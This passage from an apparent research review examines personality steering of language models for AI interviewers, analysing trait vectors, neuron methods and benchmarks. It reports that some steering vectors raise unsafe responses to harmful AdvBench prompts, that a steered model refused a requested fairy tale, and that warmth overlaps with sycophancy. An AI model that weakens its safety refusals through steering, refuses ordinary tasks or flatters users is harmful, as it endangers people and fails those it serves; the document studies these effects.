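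*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) found much the same with 53 traits in two other open models. Both models showed strong empathy without steering. Vectors had the largest effects on styles the models normally avoid, such as hyperbole and sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). Vectors may therefore be more useful for making an AI interviewer less warm than for making it warmer.

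"Self-interested" reached only 20.8. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model's safety training, but their other results make that doubtful. When they steered Llama 3 8B on a separate benchmark, the same end of agreeableness scored 4.75 out of 5. They also had three human experts rate 200 steered answers to a different set of questions, again at strengths from −1 to +2. The experts gave "self-interested" an average of 2.38 out of 5 and "careless" 2.22. In the table above, the order is reversed, with averages over the same strengths of 11 out of 100 for "self-interested" and 46 for "careless". How hard a trait is to steer seems to depend on the model and the questions as well as on the trait.

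Lambert compares the vectors to sliders because scores on a Big Five questionnaire rose almost linearly with α for nine of the ten. The researchers had rewritten the questionnaire as everyday scenarios, since models' descriptions of themselves often differ from their behavior. The scores in the table rise much less evenly. Raising α from 0 to 1 adds 39.6 points to "outgoing", and raising it from 1 to 2 adds 12.7. For "nervous", the same two steps add 32.6 and 51.2. A developer who wanted a slightly more outgoing interviewer would need to measure the effect of each setting.

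Vectors can also be applied too strongly. In *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering*, Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky (2024) extracted vectors for 179 traits from Llama 3 8B and applied them with a slightly different formula. Strengths between 1.3 and 1.4 worked well, higher ones produced garbled text, and much lower ones changed very little. The scores in the table measure only the trait, not the quality of the prose.

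Vectors can also be combined. Adding "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness, and subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high while lowering agreeableness. The effects can differ in size. According to Lambert, adding "inventive" and "outgoing" together raised extraversion by 1.13 points on the five-point scale but openness by only 0.20.

These two combinations could be useful for interviewing, because extraversion and agreeableness share warmth but differ in dominance. Adding the two vectors should make an interviewer warmer without making it pushier, and subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" should make it more dominant without making it colder. Feng and colleagues didn't score dominance or warmth, so these are predictions.

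### Traits that overlap

Feng and colleagues call their vectors "approximately orthogonal", meaning roughly at right angles. Adding a vector doesn't move the activations along another vector at right angles to it. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

Several pairs of different traits have similarities far from 0, though Lambert calls such similarities small. "Calm" and "dependable" have a similarity of 0.751, "outgoing" and "careless" 0.635 (an angle of about 51 degrees), and "nervous" and "careless" 0.601. For comparison, "outgoing" and "solitary", which should be opposites, have a similarity of −0.843. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model learned stereotypes from its training text, in which calm people are often reliable and sociable people are often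 careless.

Steering one trait can also change others, by varying amounts. In one test, Feng and colleagues kept the strength of "outgoing" at 1 and raised "compassionate" from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion hardly changed (84.2 to 86.1). In another, applying only "nervous", at strength 2, raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4. The side effects also added up, as steering with "inventive" and "nervous" together gave a carelessness score of 11.2, exactly the unsteered score plus the increases from each vector alone.

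These results are encouraging, but Feng and colleagues did not report the same test for "outgoing" and "careless", which overlap more. This matters for interviewing because an interviewer that became careless as it became more outgoing might skip a question or misread an answer.

Traits combine less reliably when steering is stronger. Zeng and colleagues tried all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3 8B, with each vector at strength 2.5. In 64 pairs, the model expressed both traits well. In 67, one trait dominated, and in 40, each trait fell more than 20 points below the score it reached alone. In all 40 of these failures, the model hardly showed either trait by default. Some failures were to be expected, since the list contains near-opposites such as "optimistic" and "somber", and the strength was above PERSONA's limit of 2 per trait. Still, adding several vectors at once doesn't guarantee that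 all of them will take effect.

One way to keep trait vectors from interfering with each other is to make them perpendicular. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that doing this for every pair made steering much weaker, so it adjusted only pairs with a similarity above 0.5. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) instead learns each new direction from activations that the earlier vectors have already shifted. Even nearly perpendicular vectors can affect the same behaviours, as in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), where vectors for traits such as autonomy and persistence had similarities of at most 0.086.

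Warmth and sycophancy may be the most troublesome overlap for an interviewer. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that even after the researchers separated the two vectors, hardly any of their training examples were warm without being sycophantic. A vector made from such examples could make an interviewer friendlier but also quicker to agree with whatever the respondent just said.

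### Choosing the coefficients for one reply

Before each reply, PERSONA runs the model once to analyse the situation. The prompt describes a default personality that is high in agreeableness and conscientiousness, moderate in extraversion and openness, and low in neuroticism. The model then outputs an adjustment from −2 to +2 for each trait, using guidance in the prompt such as raising agreeableness for emotional support and lowering it for critical feedback.

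The program drops any coefficient with an absolute value of 0.5 or less, so that weak and possibly conflicting adjustments don't add noise. For each remaining trait, it uses the vector for the high end if the coefficient is positive and the vector for the low end if it is negative. It multiplies each vector by the absolute value of its coefficient, then adds the sum of these vectors to the model's activations at one layer while the model writes its reply.

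Suppose a model is running the bus survey and a woman types, "I missed my daughter's school play because the 5:40 never came." The analysis step might produce these coefficients, which are invented:

| Trait | Coefficient | What the program adds |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.6 | 0.6 × consistent |
| Conscientiousness | +0.3 | nothing, because 0.3 is below the threshold |
| Extraversion | −0.8 | 0.8 × solitary |
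| Agreeableness | +1.5 | 1.5 × compassionate |
| Neuroticism | −0.7 | 0.7 × calm |

At layer 20, the program then replaces h with

h + 0.6 · consistent + 0.8 · solitary + 1.5 · compassionate + 0.7 · calm

and the model writes something quiet and sympathetic. If the woman's next message is "Anyway, what else do you need?", the program calculates five new coefficients.

The overlaps between vectors partly undo the threshold's effect here. "Calm" and "dependable" have a similarity of 0.751, so if both vectors have length 1, adding 0.7 of "calm" moves the activations by 0.7 × 0.751 = 0.53 in the "dependable" direction, which is more than the 0.3 that the program had dropped.

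By default, PERSONA analyzes only the current turn. Unlike Herr Schneider's state machine, it has no mechanism to slow changes in personality, so an interviewer could go from +2 to −2 on agreeableness between two questions. A respondent might find that strange even if each reply suited its turn.

Feng and colleagues leave some details unclear. They drop a coefficient of exactly 0.5 in the main text but keep it in the pseudo-code and in their example of Elena, a public defender who turns down a lunch invitation to prepare for court. That example also subtracts "outgoing" where the pseudo-code would add "solitary", which is not quite the same direction. More importantly, the pseudo-code rescales every vector to length 1, while the formula in the main text doesn't. If the original vectors are much longer than 1, a coefficient of 2 in a conversation would be a far weaker push than a coefficient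 of 2 in the steering table.

Adding the trait vectors slows replies only slightly. On a powerful graphics processor, it increased the average reply time by 5.5 percent, from 11.24 to 11.86 seconds.

A developer would also need to check the system prompt for personality cues. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently overrode trait vectors. If an interviewer's system prompt includes "Remain neutral and professional", a vector for compassion may have little effect.

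### Eight hundred simulated scenes

To test the whole system, Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called PERSONA-EVOLVE. It has 100 dialogues, each with its own character and eight scenes. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the characters, their emotional storylines, and the scenes, and people checked their quality. Each scene comes with an expected emotion and a description of how the character should respond.

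One character is Marcus Johnson, who runs a food truck. In one scene, a trade association invites him to its weekly meetings while his queue is growing and tomorrow's preparation hasn't started. He should sound overwhelmed. Without steering, Marcus politely thanks the association and explains that he needs to manage his time better. With steering, he begins "Yeah, yeah, I hear you" and complains about the generator and the health inspector.

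For every scene, GPT-4.1 mini compared a steered reply with an unsteered one from the same model. The table shows how often it chose the steered reply, so 50 percent would mean no preference.

| Model | Fits the expected traits and emotion | "Information fidelity" | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 78.0% | 61.3% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.7% | 61.4% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 84.8% | 59.3% | 85.4% |
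| Qwen3 4B | 92.2% | 49.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.9% | 57.2% | 83.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 74.3% | 48.0% | 73.2% |

Steered replies won between 73.2 and 90.8 percent of the comparisons overall, but only 48.0 to 61.4 percent on information fidelity. Qwen3 4B had the best overall score and almost the worst score on information fidelity. With 800 comparisons, the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way, so the information fidelity results for Qwen3 4B and Ministral 8B are not distinguishable from 50 percent.

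The name "information fidelity" is misleading. Feng and colleagues interpret the lower scores as a sign that factual accuracy is hard to maintain, but they prompted the judge to choose the reply with more "insightfulness", described as depth and analytical reasoning. Since a reply can be insightful and wrong, no part of the benchmark measures whether steering made replies less accurate.

It is also unclear how Feng and colleagues obtained vectors for all six models. They say they used Qwen2.5 7B to extract them, but a trait vector makes sense only in the model it came from. The 500th number in one model's activations doesn't correspond to the 500th in another's, and if the lists differ in length, they can't be added. Presumably the researchers repeated the extraction on each model, though they don't say so or report which layer they used for the others. The best layer also varies between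 models. Zeng and colleagues most often got the best results at layer 20 in Qwen3 8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. The win rates therefore probably show that the procedure works on many models, not that one set of vectors does.

### Whether adapting helped, or only steering

The only baseline for PERSONA on this benchmark was the same model without steering. A win could mean that adjusting the traits at each turn helps, or just that pushing the model away from its default manner helps.

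The second explanation is quite plausible. The unsteered Qwen2.5 7B scores 96.1 for calmness and 93.5 for dependability, but each dialogue had to include at least one scene of frustration, complaint or disappointment. A model that was a little more nervous and less polished in every scene, without adapting to any of them, might also have beaten the default version much of the time.

Three further opponents would help to settle the question. One would use the character's average coefficients at every turn. Another would replay coefficients that the system had predicted for different scenes, like the replayed patient in the test suggested for Herr Schneider. The last would receive the predicted adjustments in words, such as "Be much more anxious and a little less organised in this reply". This opponent matters because PERSONA analyses each scene before it replies and the unsteered model doesn't,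 so some of the benefit may come from that analysis rather than from the vectors.

Feng and colleagues did test some variations of their own system on Qwen2.5 7B, again with the unsteered model as the opponent.

| Variation | Overall win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 83.4% |
| Coefficients rounded to nine values | 82.1% |
| Coefficients rounded to five values | 80.5% |
| Only −1, 0 or +1 allowed | 75.2% |
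| Analysis includes the last three turns | 81.9% |
| Analysis includes all turns | 80.9% |
| Threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.5 | 82.4% |
| Threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.5 | 81.6% |

The largest drop, 8.2 points, came from allowing only three values. Feng and colleagues conclude that fine control over intensity is essential, but this version also caps intensity at 1, so it may have done worse because it was weaker. It still won three quarters of the comparisons, which suggests that most of the advantage does not come from fine adjustment. The other differences are between 1 and 3 points and could be due to chance.

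Considering more of the conversation did not improve the model's choices, which Feng and colleagues attribute to outdated signals from earlier turns. But each scene in this benchmark describes its own situation, so earlier turns offer little useful information. In a real interview, a respondent who gives shorter and shorter answers may be losing patience, and a system that considers only the latest message would miss the trend.

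The published judging prompt also has problems. It always puts the steered reply first and labels the replies "Steered" and "Non-steered". If the researchers used the prompt as printed, the labels identified the new system's reply to the judge. The judge chose the two replies about equally often for insightfulness, so it didn't automatically pick the steered one, but the labels could still have raised the other win rates. Removing the labels and randomising the order would be easy.

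Feng and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 mini's trait scores for the 200 steered answers with those of the three experts, and found an average correlation of 0.91. This is good evidence that the model can recognise a trait, although high correlations were easier to get because the sample mixed answers from strengths of −1 to +2. The experts did not compare steered and unsteered replies on PERSONA-EVOLVE, so the win rates have not been checked against human judgements.

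### Effects on facts and safety

An interviewer that changes its manner must still get its facts right, for instance when it explains what a survey means by "job". Feng and colleagues ran PERSONA on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Model | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, PERSONA | TruthfulQA, unsteered | TruthfulQA, PERSONA |
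|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 70% | 63% | 66% |
| Qwen 4B | 66% | 67% | 52% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 64% | 53% | 53% |

Accuracy on MMLU barely changed, but the model was hardly steered on those questions. PERSONA predicted coefficients close to zero for them, and the threshold removes coefficients that small. The result shows that PERSONA can detect when a question doesn't call for a change of personality, but not that a model keeps its knowledge while it is strongly steered towards compassion or nervousness.

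On TruthfulQA, the system raised dependability, and the two Qwen models improved by 2 or 3 points. The unsteered model's dependability was already near its maximum, so it is unclear why raising it would help.

Leaving steering on can seriously impair a model's reasoning. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, induced high and low levels of each Big Five trait in four small models by adjusting individual neurons rather than adding vectors. All ten settings lowered accuracy on a set of hard reasoning problems, and low extraversion caused the largest average loss, 39.5 points. The same settings raised scores on a test of following instructions by 11 to 15 points. Adding vectors may do less harm, but a fair test would have to keep them on while the model answers factual questions.

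Steering can also affect whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Feng and colleagues tested this on AdvBench, a collection of harmful prompts, by applying each vector to Qwen2.5 7B at strength 1. The unsteered model gave an unsafe response to 25.3 percent of the prompts. "Inventive" raised the rate to 29.8 percent and "careless" to 29.1 percent, while "consistent" lowered it to 20.5 percent and "nervous" to 21.1 percent. "Compassionate" and "outgoing", the two vectors an interviewer would probably use most, changed it by only 1.2 percentage points each, in opposite directions. The researchers tested one vector at a time, but in a conversation PERSONA can add five at once, each with a coefficient of up to 2.

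## Choosing neurons or trait features to suit the situation

Feng and colleagues' PERSONA system can change how much compassion a reply shows, but it adds the same "compassionate" vector whether someone is describing a funeral or a late bus. A model may produce compassion slightly differently in the two cases. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 therefore select neurons, narrow aspects of a trait or trained modules based on the situation. Their developers tested them mostly on single written questions, and never in an interview.

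Most of these systems use ideas from trait activation theory, which the psychologists Robert Tett and Dawn Burnett published in 2003 to explain performance at work. According to the theory, a trait shows in someone's behaviour when the situation contains a cue for it. For example, an agreeable person has more chance to be kind when a colleague is in tears than when working on a spreadsheet. Whole Trait Theory describes how widely a person's states vary, and trait activation theory adds a claim about which situations bring out which traits.

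### How IRIS finds neurons for each topic

*Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes IRIS (Identify, Retrieve, Steer), a method that changes individual neurons and needs no training. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that computes a single number, and it counts as active when that number is above zero. The developer specifies which trait to show, and IRIS selects the neurons. PERSONA, by contrast, automatically determines how much of each trait a reply needs.

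To identify the neurons, the researchers sorted a large set of questions into 30 topics, such as money, music and relationships. For each trait and topic, the model answers the questions under a prompt for the high end of the trait and again under a prompt for the low end. The program then calculates, for every neuron,

ΔP = P⁺ − P⁻

where P⁺ is the share of tokens on which the neuron is active in the high-trait answers, and P⁻ is the same share in the low-trait answers. If ΔP is above 10 percentage points, the neuron is "positive" for that trait and topic. If it is below −10 points, the neuron is "negative", and the program ignores everything in between. For example, a neuron that is active on 62 percent of tokens in agreeable answers about money and 45 percent in disagreeable ones has a ΔP of 17 points, so it is positive for agreeableness and money.

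Wei and colleagues justify the split by topic with a map of neuron activity. On this map, two topics within one trait can be as far apart as two different traits, and similar topics tend to be close together. But the map is based on how often each neuron was active, not on how that differed between the two prompts. Answers about money and answers about music contain different words, so they would probably activate different neurons even if the model expressed agreeableness the same way in both.

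### Comparing a new question with thirty topics

When a new question arrives, the program again measures how the model's activity differs between the two opposite prompts. This gives a list of differences, Δv, with one entry per neuron. Each topic t has a stored list, v_t, which contains the activation probabilities of that topic's positive and negative neurons and zeros for all the others. The program compares the lists by cosine similarity:

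similarity(t) = (v_t · Δv) / (‖v_t‖ × ‖Δv‖)

In words, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both lists. A function called softmax then turns the 30 similarities into weights that add up to 1:

e_t = exp(similarity(t)) / (the sum of exp(similarity) over all 30 topics)

Suppose the commuter in the bus survey writes about losing half an hour's pay, and his message has a similarity of 0.8 to the money topic and 0.2 to each of the other 29. Since exp(0.8) is 2.23 and exp(0.2) is 1.22, the sum is 2.23 + 29 × 1.22, or about 37.6. Money gets a weight of 0.059 and each of the other topics gets 0.032. Money therefore gets less than twice the weight of fashion or sport, and the other 29 topics together get 94 percent of the total.

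Wei and colleagues use softmax to "accentuate the distinctions" between topics, but here it shrinks a 4 to 1 ratio to 1.8 to 1. Developers who want a sharper choice usually divide the similarities by a small number, called the temperature, before applying the exponential. At a temperature of 0.1, money would get 93 percent of the weight. The published formula has no temperature, so the retrieval step as written only mildly favours the best topic.

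In practice the tilt may be even milder. The entries in v_t are probabilities, so they are never negative, but Δv is usually negative for neurons for the low end of the trait. Those neurons lower the similarity even when the topic matches perfectly, so a score of 0.8 is probably too high.

The program also doesn't find the right topic very often. Wei and colleagues trained a separate classifier to label each question's topic, then checked whether IRIS ranked that topic among the highest. It was in the top two for 6.1 to 27.2 percent of questions, depending on the trait and the test set. Picking two of the 30 topics at random would succeed 6.7 percent of the time. The researchers call their results "high accuracy", which is hard to accept, though the classifier may also be wrong about some questions.

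### Amplifying and silencing neurons

While the model writes, IRIS raises the value n of each positive neuron:

n′ = n + γ × a₉₅ × (the sum of e_t × f(ΔP) over the topics for which the neuron is positive)

Here γ sets the overall strength, and a₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's values during the first step, so the push is proportional to the neuron's normal values. The function f gives more weight to neurons with a larger difference between the two prompts. It is 0.38 when ΔP is 10 points and 0.97 when ΔP is 50 points.

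For the neuron with a ΔP of 17 points, f is 0.55. If γ is 1.4 and a₉₅ is 2, the largest possible push is 1.4 × 2 × 0.55 = 1.54. If the neuron is positive only for money, IRIS multiplies this by 0.059 and adds 0.09. If it is positive for all 30 topics, with the same ΔP in each, the weights add up to 1 and IRIS adds the full 1.54, whatever the commuter wrote about. With a plain softmax, IRIS therefore mostly amplifies neurons that matter in many topics, which is nearly the opposite of adapting to the situation. This could still be a good way to steer, because a neuron that distinguishes agreeable from disagreeable answers in 30 topics is unlikely to have done so by chance.

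IRIS also silences negative neurons by capping their value at zero, but only those from topics with a weight above 0.10. No topic in the example has that much weight. A topic would reach it only if its similarity were about 1.17 higher than all the others', on a scale from −1 to 1. Either the researchers' program has a temperature that they don't mention, or it hardly ever silences anything. They report that fluency was stable when they raised the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20, as one would expect if neither setting had any effect.

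### Scores close to the maximum

Wei and colleagues tested IRIS on two sets of questions. PersonalityBench describes situations designed to bring out a trait, such as telling someone about a dent in his new car. The model answers once with the trait raised and once with it lowered. GPT-4o scores each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it shows the intended high or low level of the trait, and the two scores are added for a maximum of 10. SPBench, which the team created, works the same way but covers all 30 topics evenly, with three questions per topic for each trait. The table gives Llama 3 8B's average score across the five traits.

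| Method | PersonalityBench | SPBench |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 8.39 | 8.70 |
| Detailed prompt | 9.43 | 9.10 |
| Adding a trait vector | 8.20 | 7.39 |
| NPTI, an earlier neuron method without topics | 9.43 | 9.09 |
| IRIS | 9.59 | 9.26 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.61 | 9.27 |

IRIS scores almost as well as fine-tuning without requiring training, but most of the methods score so close to 10 that it is hard to distinguish them. On another model, Qwen3 8B, IRIS scored 9.89 and NPTI 9.83.

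On PersonalityBench, IRIS's entire lead over NPTI comes from openness, where it scored 9.63 against 8.50. Without that trait, NPTI would lead by 9.67 to 9.57. The SPBench result is more convincing because IRIS beat NPTI on all five traits, though mostly by small margins. For agreeableness, the trait an interviewer would probably use most, the short prompt beat IRIS on both tests.

Neither test shows that adapting to the topic helped, because the researchers don't report running IRIS with equal weights for all 30 topics. The tests also give the highest scores to the strongest display of a trait, not the amount that suits the situation. When steered towards extraversion, the model ended one sample answer by writing "Let's keep the PARTY GOING!!!" three times, which few respondents would want from an interviewer.

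Human raters also preferred IRIS, by a modest margin. Five psychology graduate students ranked answers from four methods without knowing which method had produced each answer. They put IRIS first 35.4 percent of the time, the detailed prompt 29.2 percent, NPTI 19.1 percent and the short prompt 16.3 percent. Four equally good methods would each come first about 25 percent of the time.

### When a trait gets in the way of the task

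Wei and colleagues acknowledge that steering can make a model worse at following instructions. In one test, they steered the model towards low openness and asked for a fairy tale about a magical creature that helps someone in exchange for stories. The model produced complaints about people who ask for favours and never wrote the tale. When they used a prompt or NPTI instead, it produced complaints but then wrote a tale.

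The researchers count this partly in IRIS's favour, because a person with little imagination might well refuse, and it is odd to complain about a task and then do it imaginatively. But GPT-4o's personality score covers only the trait, so a refusal can score well. Some of IRIS's advantage on openness may have come from answers like this one. A developer might choose low openness for an interviewer that has to stick to a script, but the interviewer might then refuse to discuss anything hypothetical.

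IRIS also changed how well Llama 3 8B solved school mathematics problems. The model got 78.8 percent right without steering, 69.3 percent with low openness, 72.4 percent with high agreeableness and 79.8 percent with low agreeableness. Scores on a common sense test stayed within two points of the unsteered 75.1 percent. Wei and colleagues describe the decline as marginal, which is fair for common sense but not for mathematics. An interviewer rarely has to do sums but must keep track of what a respondent has said, which neither test measures.

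### Steering only the facets a question calls for

Psychologists divide each Big Five trait into six narrower facets. For example, warmth and assertiveness are both facets of extraversion. A developer who steers by facet could change one without changing the other.

Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Persona Control by Trait-Activated Routing*, made a vector for each of the 30 facets. They had a GPT-5-class model write 500 short sentences per facet, half showing the facet and half showing its opposite in the same scenario. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a longer list of mostly zeros. Each entry in the longer list, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognisable thing, so a vector built from a few features should contain less unrelated material than a plain difference of averages.

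Before each reply, the model reads the question and picks the facets relevant to it. A request for writing advice, for example, should activate openness but not extraversion. The program adds only the vectors for the chosen facets, so that the others don't interfere with them.

The researchers tested this on 26 fictional characters, using 44 questions adapted from a personality questionnaire. A character counted as correct only if GPT-4o's ratings of the answers matched it on all five traits. When the questions included some context, facet vectors combined with a prompt got 88.5 percent of the characters right on both Qwen3 4B and Mistral 7B, while the prompt alone got 30.7 percent on Qwen and 42.3 percent on Mistral. The best versions of simpler vectors, made by subtracting averages, did nearly as well. They got 81.0 percent on Qwen and 84.7 percent on Mistral, a difference of two characters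 and one character. But on Mistral, the simpler vectors produced repetition, lapses out of character and similar faults in 25.6 percent of replies, compared with 3.8 percent for the facet vectors with a prompt.

The experiment didn't test adding all the vectors at once, so it doesn't show whether choosing among them helped. The questions also made the choice unusually easy, because each was written to measure one particular trait. A remark like "It's a bus" would be much harder to match to a facet.

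### Training the choice into the model

Tang, Yang and Abbasi (2025) built *PersonaFuse* on Llama 3.1 8B. It learns during training how to choose traits to suit the situation. It has ten "experts", one for each end of each Big Five trait. Each expert is a small set of added weights, and a separate small model, the router, sets how they are mixed. *P-React* (2025) had already used a mixture of experts for the Big Five, but according to Tang, Yang and Abbasi, it did not vary the traits with the situation.

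Another language model created the training data from about 100,000 user messages. For each message, it described the social cues (such as the user's mood) and the task cues (such as a need for clear steps), named the traits a good reply would show, and wrote the reply. The researchers trained each expert on the replies for its trait, then the router on the trait labels, and finally everything together.

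These labels can confuse the user's traits with the traits that the reply should have. In one message, a user was nervous about losing a week's pay after a cancelled shift. In one part of the article, the label for the reply is high neuroticism, because the user is nervous. In another part, the label is low neuroticism, which makes more sense, since an anxious person probably doesn't want an anxious reply. Tang, Yang and Abbasi acknowledge that the labels are not always reliable.

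The router uses the same kind of softmax as IRIS, with a stated temperature of 1.0, which doesn't scale the similarities. If one expert has a similarity of 0.8 and the other nine have 0.2, the first gets a weight of 0.17 and the others get 0.09 each. Even with one perfect match and nine complete opposites, the best expert would get a weight of only 0.45.

Tang, Yang and Abbasi tested the router's contribution by replacing it with a random choice of experts. In the table, EQ-Bench and EmoBench test how well a model understands emotions, and Arena-Hard uses GPT-4 to judge answers to real users' questions.

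| Version | EQ-Bench | EmoBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.8 | 0.29 | 10.0 |
| One random expert | 53.6 | 0.34 | 9.6 |
| Two random experts | 57.3 | 0.36 | 10.1 |
| Five random experts | 56.9 | 0.36 | 9.8 |
| No training, but a prompt to consider cues and traits first | 57.7 | 0.39 | 13.6 |
| PersonaFuse | 60.6 | 0.40 | 17.9 |

The PersonaFuse paper reports that random experts brought "only limited improvements", but on EQ-Bench, two random experts achieved 87 percent of PersonaFuse's gain over ordinary fine-tuning, and the prompt achieved 88 percent without any training. The evidence for the router is much better on Arena-Hard, where random experts did not help. But PersonaFuse blends all ten experts while the random versions use at most five, so the blending could explain its advantage even there. An equal mixture of all ten would have been a better comparison,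 especially since the router's weights can't be very unequal.

In a study with 40 online participants, people preferred PersonaFuse's replies to emotional messages over those of the standard chat version of Llama 3.1 8B in 73.9 percent of comparisons, and over GPT-4o's in 57.9 percent. There were only 20 emotional messages, so the second figure could easily be due to chance. Each comparison was between two single replies, so the study doesn't show how the changing mixture would come across over a whole conversation.

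Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a similar design in *Trait Activation in Silicon*, with trained modules that can push each trait in either direction. Their system rates the situation on a standard set of dimensions, such as duty, adversity and sociality, then uses the ratings to choose the direction and strength of each push. They argue that models need this because training to be a helpful assistant leaves them stuck in a pleasant manner, even under pressure. This agrees with the finding that unsteered models score near the maximum for compassion and calmness.

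### Effects beyond personality tests

A model that scores higher for extraversion on a personality test may also behave differently in other ways. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for such effects in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. For each Big Five trait, they used a sparse autoencoder to find one feature that distinguished high-trait from low-trait reactions to the same situation, then raised or lowered it.

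They first checked that this changed the advice the model gave in everyday scenarios. Without steering, the model chose the extraverted option 44.6 percent of the time. This rose to 66.1 percent when they raised the feature and fell to 39.7 percent when they lowered it. Openness barely changed, from 51.6 percent at the low setting to 54.4 percent at the high one. *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* (2025) also found openness the hardest trait to control, whether by prompting, fine-tuning or steering.

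The model still gave usable answers at least 94 percent of the time. With plain difference vectors for neuroticism, the figure was only 14.1 percent when the vectors raised the trait and 28.3 percent when they lowered it. That comparison is somewhat unfair to plain vectors, because the researchers applied them at the layers where they had found their own features. Some plain vectors had the opposite of the intended effect, such as the one meant to raise extraversion, which reduced extraverted choices to 29.5 percent.

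Zhang and colleagues then applied the same features while the model worked through SocialEval, a test of interpersonal abilities based on social scripts. Each trait improved some abilities and weakened others:

- Raising agreeableness helped with managing anger and making ethical judgements, but hurt several tasks that required the model to assert itself or get things done.
- Raising extraversion improved self-expression and seeing another person's perspective, but made the model worse at managing details.
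- Raising neuroticism weakened rule-following and the pursuit of goals, but improved creativity.

The extraversion result matters most for interviewing. The "outgoing" and "careless" vectors overlapped in PERSONA, and here, with a different model and method, an extraverted setting came with poorer attention to detail. An interviewer steered toward extraversion might be better at understanding why a late bus upsets someone but worse at recording that it was late twice a week.

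Zhang and colleagues argue that these patterns match what psychologists have found in people. The match is weaker evidence than it seems. They report no predictions made in advance, and with five traits and the many abilities SocialEval covers, some changes were bound to resemble a known human finding. Other changes are harder to explain, such as the improvement in "capacity for social warmth" when they raised neuroticism.

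## Adapting to the user's inferred traits or to the user's own settings

Two people in the same situation may want different treatment. One commuter who loses half an hour's pay to a late bus may want sympathy, while another may only want to know how to claim the money back. A program can try to infer what each person is like and adapt to that, or it can let people set the model's personality themselves. Inference takes no effort from users but can be wrong, while settings take some effort and help only if users know what they want.

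A prototype chatbot for emotional support from 2026 estimates the user's Big Five traits after every message, then adjusts its replies using a psychological theory called the Zurich Model of Social Motivation. Its developers have tested it only on simulated users.

### The Zurich Model

The psychologist Norbert Bischof developed the Zurich Model to explain how people and other social animals decide how close to come to each other. Ortlieb and Carbon (2019), in *A Functional Model of Kitsch and Art*, apply it to people's taste in pictures, and describe its three main systems:

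- The security system deals with the feeling of warmth and protection that comes from familiar, trusted people. Its set point, called dependency, is how much of that feeling someone currently needs.
- The arousal system deals with the excitement or alarm that comes from anything unfamiliar. Its set point is called enterprise.
- The autonomy system deals with independence. Its set point, the autonomy claim, rises when someone succeeds at things. A higher autonomy claim lowers dependency and raises enterprise.

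The first two systems work like thermostats. *Steps Toward an Integrative Clinical Systems Psychology* describes each as a subtraction:

need for closeness = dependency − security felt now

appetite for excitement = enterprise − arousal felt now

A positive result makes someone approach, and a negative one makes them withdraw. Suppose a new student arrives at a party with a dependency of 7 and a security of 3, on an invented scale from 0 to 10. Her need for closeness is 7 − 3 = 4, so she stays near the one friend she knows. Her enterprise is 2 and her arousal is 6, which gives 2 − 6 = −4, so she avoids strangers. A month later she has done well in her exams, and her autonomy claim has risen. Her dependency is now 2 and her enterprise is 7. At the same party, with the same security and arousal, her need for closeness would be −1 and her second score would be +1, so she would leave her friend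 and talk to someone new.

The chatbot uses only part of Bischof's model. *Dynamics of personality* (2023), a review of the model, lists the three needs as security, arousal and power. The chatbot's developers replace power with "affiliation", a need for closeness to other people, which Ortlieb and Carbon treat as part of the security system. They also leave out the thermostat, so the program never estimates how secure a user feels at the moment or compares that with a set point. The program uses the needs only as headings for a table of instructions, so even a very good result for the chatbot would be little evidence for Bischof's theory.

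### From inferred traits to instructions

After each message, five GPT-4 detectors, one for each trait, analyze the whole conversation so far. Each detector outputs +1 if the user seems high on its trait, −1 if the user seems low and 0 if there is too little evidence. The program accepts a +1 or −1 only when the detector's confidence exceeds a threshold. Unlike Herr Schneider's scorer, these detectors assess the user's general personality.

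The program then looks up an instruction for every trait that isn't 0 and adds it to the prompt for the next reply.

| User's trait | Instruction if high | Instruction if low | Need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | Offer extra comfort and acknowledge worries | Reinforce stability and confidence | Security |
| Openness | Invite exploration and novelty | Keep to familiar topics | Arousal |
| Extraversion | Be energetic and sociable | Be calm and leave room for reflection | Arousal |
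| Agreeableness | Be warm, empathetic and collaborative | Be neutral and matter-of-fact | Affiliation |
| Conscientiousness | Give organised, structured guidance | Be flexible and relaxed | None |

If two instructions conflict, security takes priority over arousal. An anxious extravert, for example, would get comfort before high spirits.

The chatbot becomes more like the user on four of the five traits. The exception is neuroticism, where an anxious user gets a comforting reply. This avoids the confusion in PersonaFuse's training labels, which sometimes assigned the user's anxiety to the reply.

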